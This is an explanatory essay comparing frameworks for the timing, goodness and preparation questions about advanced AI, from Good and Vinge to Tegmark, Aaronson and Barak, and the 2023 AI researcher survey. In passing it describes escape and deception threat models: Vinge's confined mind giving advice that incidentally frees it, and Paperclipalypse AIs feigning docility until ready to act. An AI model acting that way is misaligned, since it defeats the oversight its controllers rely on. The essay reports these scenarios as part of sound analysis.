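# When, good or bad, and what to do: frameworks for organising the main questions about advanced AI

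## What are the three questions, and where do they come from?

Three questions organise much of the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that could match or outdo people at most kinds of thinking. The *timing question* is when, if ever, machines will match or surpass human intelligence. The *sign question* is whether the overall effect of advanced AI will be good (positive) or bad (negative). The *preparedness question* is what people should do before such machines exist. A *framework* is a scheme that divides a large subject into questions like these and shows how their answers combine.

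*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans can do. Definitions vary, and forecasts can change a lot depending on which one is used. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. For example, one person's AGI timeline might include a 20% chance that it arrives by 2030, a 60% chance that it arrives by 2050 and a small chance that it never arrives. An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, making progress much faster.

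### Good's machine and Vinge's date

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than most of the field. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine that could design a better one, and wrote that an "explosion" would then follow. He thought it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Muehlhauser's (2012) history of such ideas dates both the intelligence explosion and the call for human-friendly goals to this report.

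The better-known version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. People would then need to invent nothing further, provided the first machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The preparedness question is about that proviso, which later writers often omit when they quote the argument.

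Good also came close to naming the sign question. To value such a machine, he started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine must be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". He suggested a "megakeynes", a million times the value of Keynes, because the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he also raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant. He was surer of the size of the effect than of its direction, as many people have been since.

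His opening sentence made human survival depend on the *early* construction of the machine, so in 1965 he was leaning towards expecting a good outcome. But Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reproduces a biographical note that Good submitted for an award in 1998, at the age of 82. Writing of himself in the third person, Good suspected that "survival" in that sentence should now be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. In the passage that Barrat quotes, Good changes his view of the outcome but does not withdraw the explosion itself, which is decent evidence that the two are separate matters.

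In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. ("Singularity" was his word for the point beyond which existing models of the world stop working.) He acknowledged that enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so he gave a date range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century did not come true, while Vinge's range has about four years left.

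Vinge based the forecast mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he explained how the forecast could be wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and hardware progress could level off before anything "woke up". He returned to that possibility in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which is listed with his essays in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* on his own site.

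In his abstract, Vinge follows the forecast with two questions: "Is such progress avoidable?" and, if not, can people guide events so that they survive? He thought it was unavoidable because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also doubted that confinement would work, since a mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to think up helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. Strict built-in rules would make a machine less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the unconstrained ones. He thought people could still have some influence because they start the process and have some freedom over its initial conditions, though he conceded that nobody may know which nudge is the right one.

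### From forecasts to arguments

Good and Vinge wrote in the manner of people thinking aloud. The philosopher David Chalmers took the same material and laid it out as premises and a conclusion, so that a sceptic would have to say which step fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

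1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++ soon after, on the same condition.
4. Superintelligence will therefore arrive in the end, if no defeater stops it.

A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to create them. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these loose values because the argument matters even if the date is far off. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades of 2010, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

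The third premise carries the explosion, and the arithmetic behind it is simple. Chalmers separates a *speed explosion* from an intelligence explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and suppose the designers are themselves machines running on the latest processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never passes four years. In an intelligence explosion the machines get cleverer as well as, or instead of, faster. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, ability passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation. If the gains shrink instead, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and onward, ability levels off about 21% above where it began, and nothing explodes. Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of the obstacles inside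 the loop itself, though he still found it plausible that the loop would overcome them. (The laws of physics would cap either process in the end.)

The debate is still about diminishing returns, but the feedback loop is now described more concretely. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, examines a loop that runs through AI companies' ordinary work of writing code, designing experiments and training the next system. It concludes that if AI automates that work, feedback could outpace diminishing returns. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes loops that need only better software, loops that also need better chip designs, and loops that need more chip production as well, so a person can expect one kind of explosion and doubt another.

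In his introduction, Chalmers asks three questions: whether there is good reason to expect an intelligence explosion; how people can maximise the chances of a good outcome if one is possible; and what place humans would have afterwards, in particular those who had uploaded their minds to computers. The first question is about whether to expect an explosion rather than when. Chalmers expressly declines to settle whether the outcome would be good or bad, on the ground that people are uncertain both about what such a world would be like and about how to value it.

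In a 2012 book chapter on the intelligence explosion, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon reduced the list to two questions: how likely is an intelligence explosion, and what should be done about it? They argued that there is a significant chance of human-level AI within a century and that superintelligence would follow fairly quickly, then discussed the consequences and what people could do now. They avoided detailed stories about the future and relied instead on outcomes that many different paths could lead to, so their argument still holds if any one path proves impossible.

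The version closest to the three questions comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. In an interview about his book *Life 3.0*, published as *Transcript* (Davey, 2017), Tegmark said the world's leading AI researchers totally disagree on "two very basic questions": when, if ever, superhuman general AI will arrive, and what will happen if AI gets beyond the human level. He found it boring to quibble about whether people should worry, and wanted to ask what they can concretely do today to improve the odds. His reason has some force even for people who expect AGI late. If the answers will be needed in thirty years, and the problems are hard enough to take thirty years, the work has to start now.

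Preparation has since come to mean more than keeping a single machine docile, which was Good's aim. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress happening in just a few years. Keeping one machine docile would not deal with most of the problems it lists, which include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings whose welfare might matter morally.

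### What a framework separates, and what it can hide

Such a framework is most clearly useful when people reach the same conclusion for different reasons. In the interview that Davey published, Tegmark describes researchers who see no need to worry because they think superhuman AI is centuries away or will never come. Others expect it to turn out fine, as the natural next step in evolution. Still others think machines will only ever be tools, never far beyond humans. All of them would answer no to a poll that asked "Are you worried?", but different evidence should change their minds. A run of fast progress should trouble someone who was counting on centuries, but not someone who expects a good outcome. Asking separately about when superhuman AI will arrive and whether the outcome will be good or bad brings out this difference.

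But a list of questions also makes assumptions. "When will machines surpass human intelligence?" can have a single date as its answer only if intelligence is one quantity that people can compare across very different systems. Chalmers noticed that he was assuming this and tried to do without it. He replaced intelligence with narrower capacities: one that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, and others that may or may not rise with it. The argument survives, but it is now about particular abilities. He finds an explosion in the capacity to do science more plausible than one in the capacity to be happy, and he suspects that wisdom may track intelligence less closely than calculation does.

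Vinge also asked whether the progress was avoidable. The short lists of Muehlhauser and Salamon and of Tegmark don't list this question separately. Chalmers discussed prevention, but mostly as part of the forecast, as one of his defeaters alongside war and lack of resources. He thought motivational defeaters, where people or machines choose not to go on, were the most likely, but he doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he turned to what people should do, he mainly asked how to design AI so that things go well.

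A decision not to build the machines can be treated as part of the timing question, under "if ever", or as one answer to the preparedness question. The choice matters because a forecast of timing can include an unstated assumption about policy. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance by 2060. That figure includes a guess about whether governments will forbid it. If a government reads the 80% as a fact about the technology and concludes that a ban would be hopeless, it is treating a guess about what governments will do as evidence of what they can do. Vinge stated his answer openly, so readers could dispute it.

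His answer also depended on a picture of competition, and similar pictures appear throughout the literature. The *single-race assumption* is that AI development is one contest with one track, one finish line and one winner. In Good's account, machines race against humans, and the explosion leaves human intelligence "far behind". In Tegmark's, power races against wisdom, and people must learn to manage technology as fast as it grows stronger. In Vinge's case against bans, rivals race each other. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy described the same kind of race when they told Chalmers that the United States would not block AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

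These races are easy to confuse, and they may not have the same competitors. Vinge himself thought the easier route to superhuman intelligence was probably for people to work ever more closely with computers, and in that case it is hard to say who would be competing with whom.

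## How do the main frameworks sort the possible futures?

The simplest way to combine the questions of when advanced AI will arrive and whether it will be good or bad is to treat each pair of answers as a position. Tegmark did this in his 2017 book. Later frameworks divide the future into branching worlds, levels of social change, or the outcomes that experts expect. People grouped together in one framework can be far apart in another.

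### Tegmark's grid

The grid sorts people by when they think superhuman AI will arrive, if ever, and whether they think it will be good or bad for humanity. ReadinGraphics' *Book Summary* lists three camps in this grid, the digital utopians, the techno-skeptics and the beneficial-AI movement, and places Tegmark in the last. Digital utopians think superhuman AI could arrive this century and are confident that it will turn out well. Techno-skeptics think it is centuries away, if it is possible at all. People in the beneficial-AI movement also think it could arrive this century, but they think the result could be very good or very bad, depending on what people do before it arrives.

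Tegmark's *Life 3.0* defines AGI as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. This is a demanding milestone, because a system that did worse than people at even one such task would not qualify.

Utopians and skeptics both think worry is misplaced, but for different reasons. The chance of a bad outcome is the chance that superhuman AI arrives multiplied by the chance that things go badly if it does. To use invented figures, a skeptic might give it a 2% chance of arriving this century and a 50% chance of going badly if it comes, for a 1% chance of a bad outcome. A utopian might put arrival at 90% and a bad result at 1%, for 0.9%. Someone in the beneficial-AI movement might say 60% and 20%, for 12%. If the skeptic and the utopian learned that superhuman AI would certainly arrive in ten years, the skeptic's figure would jump from 1% to 50%, while the utopian's would only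 rise from 0.9% to 1%.

Some people don't worry about advanced AI because they doubt that anyone can work productively on the problem now, a reason that neither probability captures. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared concern about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. They read the remark as expressing this doubt. A person could share it and still think superhuman AI is both likely and dangerous.

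The beneficial-AI movement also fits the "good or bad" axis poorly, because its members think the outcome depends on what people do, whereas the utopians are making a forecast. In Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark says he is optimistic if people do the right things, and contrasts this with being optimistic that the sun will rise whatever anyone does. His examples of the right things are funding safety research, negotiating a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, and ensuring that the wealth from automation leaves everybody better off.

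The three camps leave out people who expect the machines soon and are convinced they will be a disaster. At the time, critics often treated the beneficial-AI movement as if it held that view. When the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, called prominent worriers Luddites, the Future of Life Institute's *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites* replied that the movement's goal was "not to slow down AI research" but to ensure that it could continue.

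The label "skeptic" has also become less precise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes "economic skeptics" who may accept that AGI-level capabilities are coming but expect economic transformation only in the 2040s or later. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 but a slow economic response is not a techno-skeptic by Tegmark's test, yet may agree with techno-skeptics about how urgent the issue is. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) examines whether AI will transform society at all and sets aside whether the effect will be good. Tegmark's grid combines the question of whether AI will transform society with the question of when it will arrive, as if society would change greatly as soon as it did.

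The other axis, good or bad, is just as coarse. Tegmark's own book describes twelve different futures with superintelligence. In one, humans gradually die out under a global one-child policy while AIs treat the last generations extremely well and carry on as humanity's descendants. Tegmark suggests that some people may feel better about this kind of extinction than about others. Readers have to decide whether it is good or bad before they can place it on the grid.

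### Five worlds on a tree

In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, depending on the answers to unsolved problems about hard computations. The theoretical computer scientists Aaronson and Barak borrowed the format in *Five Worlds of AI*, an April 2023 blog post, because they wanted to make people's assumptions about AI explicit. They distinguish their worlds by up to three questions: whether AI fizzles out, whether civilisation recognisably continues if it doesn't, and whether the result is good or bad.

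In AI-Fizzle, AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon. It still raises productivity and replaces some jobs, but costs climb so steeply with performance that people remain more reliable and energy-efficient for most work. Aaronson and Barak compare this to nuclear power, which thrilled people at first but decades later was still far from fulfilling most of its promise. Regulation is "not terribly important" in this scenario.

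If AI keeps improving and civilisation recognisably continues, the world is either Futurama or AI-Dystopia. Both rest on similar technical assumptions: AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, does many experts' tasks at a fraction of the cost, and remains a tool. In Futurama, it reduces poverty and widens access to health care and education, and most of its harm comes from human negligence or malice. In AI-Dystopia, it spreads surveillance, destroys jobs while enriching a tiny elite, and removes an old protection against tyranny, people's ability to refuse orders.

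Aaronson and Barak propose regulation for Futurama mostly to stop it from turning into AI-Dystopia. They want to democratise AI more than restrict it, with antitrust and open-science rules that keep power from collecting in a few companies or governments. Developers might have to put systems through trials before mass deployment, as drug makers do, and might delay some public releases. Aaronson and Barak's model is cryptography, where most academic experts think that keeping a tool from ordinary citizens does more harm than good.

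On the remaining branch, AI no longer needs human data, hardware or energy to improve, and it acts on goals of its own. In Singularia, these AIs act like "benevolent gods" and give people unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, they are hostile or indifferent, and humanity goes extinct. The name comes from a standard thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Regulation would presumably be unnecessary in Singularia, except perhaps to speed things up. In Paperclipalypse, Aaronson and Barak think anything short of a worldwide, militarily enforced shutdown might be futile, because ordinary rules would delay extinction by a few years at most. They conclude that people might want to concentrate on the other scenarios, however likely Paperclipalypse is.

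That last step is weak because it attaches a policy to each endpoint of the tree, but governments have to choose their policies before they reach one. A government that knew AI was about to outgrow human control, but not whether it would be kind, would have no idea whether to speed up or shut down development. The AIs in Paperclipalypse may even pretend to be docile tools "as in the 'Futurama' scenario" until they are ready to act, so a government could wrongly believe it was regulating Futurama. The obvious thing to work on at the fork between kind and unkind AI is how the systems acquire their goals, but the discussion of regulation doesn't mention it.

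Aaronson and Barak anticipated some of the other objections, saying that their worlds are extreme cases, that the future may be a mixture or something else, and that humanity could move from one world to another. Impagliazzo's worlds corresponded to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, so exactly one was always the real one. The AI worlds, however, depend partly on laws and people's decisions, so two societies that differ only in one election or court ruling could end up in very different worlds.

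They also concede that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia, much as people now disagree about whether modern capitalism is mainly a story of escape from poverty or of inequality. In the comments, the physicist John Preskill asked where a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg would fit. Aaronson answered that it probably belonged inside one of the existing worlds: Singularia for people who think such a life would be heaven, AI-Dystopia for those who think it would be hell, and Futurama for everyone else. The tree has no leaf for the world another reader wanted, which changes fast and dramatically in both good and bad ways, so that the overall verdict is a matter of opinion. A third reader thought that what matters about Singularia is whether any beings, human or not, lead joyful lives, which would move the line between the last two worlds.

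Two sets of forecasts suggest that the difficulty of classing futures as good or bad has practical effects. In *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 230 forecasters estimated which world we will be in when the question resolves in 2050. In *Which AI future will we get?*, a prediction market, people bet on the same five worlds.

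| World | Metaculus | *Which AI future will we get?* |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 30% |

The two crowds give similar odds that AI will matter a great deal and civilisation will recognisably continue, about 52% on Metaculus and 45% in the market. But Metaculus forecasters split that branch almost evenly between good and bad, while the bettors favoured good by four to one. A later Metaculus snapshot, with 245 forecasters, was still nearly even, at 29.9% to 26.3%. The gap could come from differences in the participants' views or in the wording, since the market's labels mention "great advances" and "great harm" but leave out the detail about surveillance and elites. The market's creator also warned that it was "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and said that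 if no world applied, the closest would win, so a mixed future would pay out as if it fitted one world exactly.

### Levels of change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, set aside when advanced AI will arrive, whether it will be good or bad, and how it compares with human minds. They think that terms such as "human-level AI" are poorly defined and misdirect attention, because a system could change society enormously without thinking like a person. A large set of separate services, none of them humanlike, would matter as much as a single artificial mind if together they did most economically useful work.

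What goes into their scheme is an AI technology or application, along with the social change it could cause. The first test is whether that change would be *practically irreversible*: could any motivated group, with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time, undo it? Electricity passes because attempting to do without it now would very likely cost an enormous number of lives. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone then look at how broad the change is, meaning how many areas of life it affects, and at how extreme it is for its time. Three levels come out:

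- *Narrowly transformative AI* could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing AI for surveillance, or of drone swarms, might already be enough.
- *Transformative AI* could irreversibly change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A telltale sign would be a rise in productivity across the whole economy.
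- *Radically transformative AI* could change the basic measures of human progress and well-being as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

The top level is based on historical estimates of world economic output and war-making capacity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot these over about four thousand years, and both curves bend sharply upward at the industrial revolution. No single technology since then has had so broad an effect on both. For this reason, the two researchers separate "as big as electricity" from "as big as the industrial revolution", a distinction that earlier writers on transformative AI had often left vague.

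This makes the scheme useful to people who think AGI is impossible, since they can still discuss whether AI might change society as much as electricity did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also ask whether the levels come in order, which neither the grid nor the tree addresses. Narrower changes would serve as warnings if they arrived first, but the possibility that AI could go straight to the radical level calls for quite different preparation. They argue that both cases deserve some preparation.

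The scheme's two tests, breadth and extremity, are separate dimensions, but its three levels form a single ladder because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose examples in which the two rise together. It isn't obvious where an extreme change in one narrow domain belongs, and a nuclear war would seem to be such a change until its effects spread. They also admit that surveillance might belong at a higher level if it led to robust authoritarianism, so the level depends on politics as well as technology.

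Irreversibility is hard to apply as a criterion. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone exclude racial and gender bias in AI systems from their scheme, arguing that the past century's progress against such bias shows it can be reversed to a significant degree. But in her paper with Prunkl, Whittlestone asks how injustices from current algorithms could have "very long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality in society". The papers might be reconciled by separating a biased program, which a company can fix, from the inequality it leaves behind, which may last. Even so, Whittlestone's work gives reasons both to include the problem in the scheme and to exclude it. Radically transformative AI might also undo changes once thought permanent, such as inequalities left by colonialism, so what counts as irreversible may depend on which kind of AI is eventually developed.

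The levels also carry no plus or minus sign. Nuclear weapons and a cure for every cancer could sit on the same rung.

### Three doctrines about outcomes

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts the views experts have stated in public by the outcome they expect. Those who hold the *dominance doctrine* expect the first actor to build superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over all others. Those who hold the *extinction doctrine* expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and then die out or be left permanently powerless. Those who hold the *replacement doctrine* expect AI to take over some or most human tasks, but expect states, markets and the human species all to survive.

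Two disagreements account for most of the differences between the three groups. People in the replacement group doubt that AI will overturn the existing economic and political order, usually because they expect slower progress. The other two groups expect superintelligence, probably soon, and think that one with the wrong goals would be impossible to contain. They disagree about whether its builders will solve the control problem in time. One group expects them to succeed, which would let whoever commands the machine dominate, while the other expects that nobody will command it. Much of their dispute is therefore about the state of one technical field, and progress or failure in that field should move people from one group to the other.

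The replacement group has by far the most varied views. It includes both the investor Marc Andreessen, who argues that technology creates more jobs than it destroys, and people who expect demand for human labour to disappear. Some of the pessimists fear an "intelligence curse", similar to what happens in countries whose rulers live off oil. A government that draws its wealth from AI workers would no longer depend on its citizens, so it would have less reason to educate them or respect their freedoms. Aaronson and Barak's tree would split the group between Futurama and AI-Dystopia, but this framework places them in one doctrine because they agree about how large the change will be.

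Individuals are harder to classify than opinions. Amadori and colleagues find that some people fit one doctrine fairly cleanly: the AI researcher Yann LeCun fits replacement, Eliezer Yudkowsky fits extinction, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner fits dominance. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, appears as a source for all three. He has written that democracies might turn a lead in AI into a "durable advantage", has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and has described a future in which AI cures most diseases and the familiar political order more or less survives. These statements are compatible, since a person can give some probability to each of three outcomes, but a taxonomy that sorts people by a single outcome will split such a person across categories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* can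 place Amodei in one category because it classifies people by how and when they expect AGI to arrive. He is its model "scaling maximalist", someone who expects larger versions of current systems, with help from AI-assisted research, to reach AGI within a few years.

Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are porous and that many experts hedge. They don't discuss the fact that none of their three doctrines corresponds to Singularia, one of the five worlds. Their scheme has no place for a superintelligence that escapes human control and turns out to be kind, or for one that stays under control while several countries share it on equal terms. The authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, and they conclude by calling for urgent international coordination to curb the risks. That doesn't make the sorting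 wrong, but it may help explain why both doctrines that include superintelligence are frightening.

The paper also shows how a group can drift between categories. It cites the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI experiments as evidence for the extinction doctrine. The Future of Life Institute published the letter, though it had earlier insisted that its movement did not want to slow research down. Its members could have changed their minds about what to do and still believe, as Tegmark's third camp does, that AI might turn out well or badly.

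### Near-term against long-term

While these frameworks were appearing, many researchers used a cruder division, between people who work on "near-term" problems such as biased algorithms and people who work on "long-term" ones such as superintelligence. Each side accused the other of neglecting what mattered. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that this single line merges four separate choices:

- *Capabilities*: whether to study the AI of today or something much more advanced.
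- *Impacts*: whether to study effects on society now or effects far in the future.
- *Certainty*: whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones.
- *Extremity*: whether to study harms of every size or give priority to the largest.

All four dimensions are matters of degree, and an issue can rank high on one and low on another. Existing face-recognition software that helped a government entrench itself for a century would combine a current capability with a long-term impact. A far more advanced system that put millions out of work in its first year would combine a future capability with an immediate impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that researchers switched between dimensions even within a single definition. For instance, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by time, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology,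 as those that arise mostly when AI is much more advanced. These criteria seemed equivalent as long as everyone assumed that advanced AI was far off. But the scaling maximalists expect AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s, so on their view a "long-term" problem may be only a few years away.

Prunkl and Whittlestone trace one public disagreement to this confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that superhuman AI could threaten human existence. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni responded by using a survey to argue that experts did not expect it any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about preparedness rather than timing, specifically whether work on the problem today was important and likely to help.

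Tegmark had already addressed the dispute in a 2017 interview that Davey published, three years before Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper: "I think we should obviously focus on both." He thought it silly to devote so few resources to the work that people studied only a small fraction of the questions. He argued that making today's computers robust saves lives now and also prepares for later work, because people who can't build a reliable laptop shouldn't expect to build a trustworthy superintelligence. Concrete problems also attract and train researchers, whom the field can't suddenly produce in twenty years' time when the harder problems are urgent.

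This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that one kind of work must crowd out the other. It is a weaker reply to Prunkl and Whittlestone, who think the line between near-term and long-term is in the wrong place, because Tegmark accepts that line and argues for work on both sides of it. The stepping-stone argument covers technical work on reliability, where methods may carry over from weak systems to strong ones. It applies much less to the lasting social effects of systems that already work as intended, and a reliable surveillance system may do more lasting damage than a faulty one. Prunkl and Whittlestone do most of their own research on the medium- to long-term effects of AI that exists now or soon will, and say they chose this area because others had neglected it.

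They also cite Tegmark's book as an example of the long-term camp's view that its problems are far bigger than the near-term ones. Tegmark can hold that view and still want work on both, though a reader who knew only which camp he was in would probably not expect him to.

### One view in four frameworks

Suppose an economist believes that by 2035 AI will match people at every cognitive task. She expects companies and governments to keep it under control, and average incomes to double. But she also expects many governments to use it to watch and manage their citizens so closely that no later opposition can undo the arrangement. She judges this a bad outcome overall, despite the higher incomes, and thinks laws on surveillance and market power would probably prevent it if legislatures passed them before 2030.

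Tegmark's grid puts her in the beneficial-AI movement because she expects AI soon and thinks the outcome depends on what people do. That movement also includes people whose main fear is that AI will pursue goals of its own, which she thinks is unlikely, and the grid does not distinguish her remedy from theirs. The tree of five worlds puts her in AI-Dystopia, which is closest to what she fears, and the regulation attached to the neighbouring world, Futurama, is close to what she wants. But the tree leaves out the doubled incomes and her deadline of 2030.

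Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme would class the AI she expects as radically transformative, since it could do most economically useful work. The permanence of the surveillance, which is central to her view, does affect the classification here, but her judgement that it is bad does not. Amadori and colleagues would put her under the replacement doctrine, because in the future she expects, states and markets survive and nobody conquers the world. That would group her with Andreessen, with whom she agrees about very little, and with people who mostly expect slower progress than she does.

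Changing one of her beliefs at a time shows what each framework responds to.

| New belief | Tegmark's grid | Five worlds | Levels | Doctrines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches people in 2150, not 2035 | Techno-skeptic | AI-Fizzle, at least for this century | No change | No change |
| The wealth outweighs the lost freedom, whatever people do | Digital utopian | Futurama | No change | No change |
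| AI escapes control and humanity dies out | No change, if work now could prevent it | Paperclipalypse | No change | Extinction |
| AI transforms surveillance and little else | Techno-skeptic, though still worried | AI-Fizzle or AI-Dystopia | Narrowly transformative | No change |
| No law could prevent the surveillance | Outside all three camps | No change | No change | No change |

The last row would matter most to a legislator asking her for advice, because she would no longer have any to give. Only Tegmark's grid shows this change, but none of its camps fits her.

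## When will machines surpass humans, and does the question have one answer?

The economist in the last example expected AI to match people at every cognitive task by 2035. Most AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 would have called that early, but their forecasts depended on how the question was worded. On average, they gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing humans by 2047 under one wording and by 2116 under another, though the two wordings describe nearly the same event.

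### Two questions, 69 years apart

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round, which received responses from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. They answered in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT came out, so the results reflect what researchers thought then.

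Grace explains in *FAQ* that the team wrote to about 20,000 authors, everyone whose contact details they could find. To keep concern about AI from affecting who replied, they paid people to answer and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% took part. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia replied less often than others and expected human-level machines sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given somewhat earlier dates.

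The team gave most respondents a random subset of the questions, so it could word the same question differently for comparable groups and compare their answers. It found large *framing effects*, which are changes in people's answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content.

*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. On average, the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The corresponding dates for full automation, based on 774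 answers, were 2037 and 2116.

This gap is puzzling because jobs consist largely of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every job, or come close. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, which was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, but they point to some differences in how the questions were set up. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before dating full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of such a job, they may well give a later date than they would if they were thinking about tasks in general.

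Another change of wording doubled the estimated time until HLMI. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the first group, a 50% chance was 17 years away, and for the second it was 34. Counting from 2023, those dates are 2040 and 2057, on either side of the published 2047.

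The published date is also an average that may not match any individual's opinion. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The group's probability for a given year is therefore the mean of everyone's fitted probability for that year. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2050 and another gives it 10%. Their combined "50% date" is 2050, though neither thinks the chance by then is 50%. Similarly, the 10% chance by 2027 could come from a population who all think HLMI is unlikely by then, or from a small group who are sure of it.

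A gamma curve always rises towards 100%, so the average counts a respondent who thinks HLMI will never come as someone who expects it very late, and the "if ever" in the timing question is lost. For people who gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, a 50% date 93 years ahead comes entirely from the curve's shape beyond their last answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls.

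Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier and the date for full automation moved forty-eight years earlier. The dates for the 32 individual tasks included in both surveys, such as folding laundry or assembling Lego, moved one year earlier on average. The full automation date had previously moved later, from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 one. Forecasters whose date shifts by almost half a century in little over a year probably had little evidence to base it on. Grace herself calls the numbers rough estimates, but defends collecting them, arguing that every AI policy already relies on somebody's guess.

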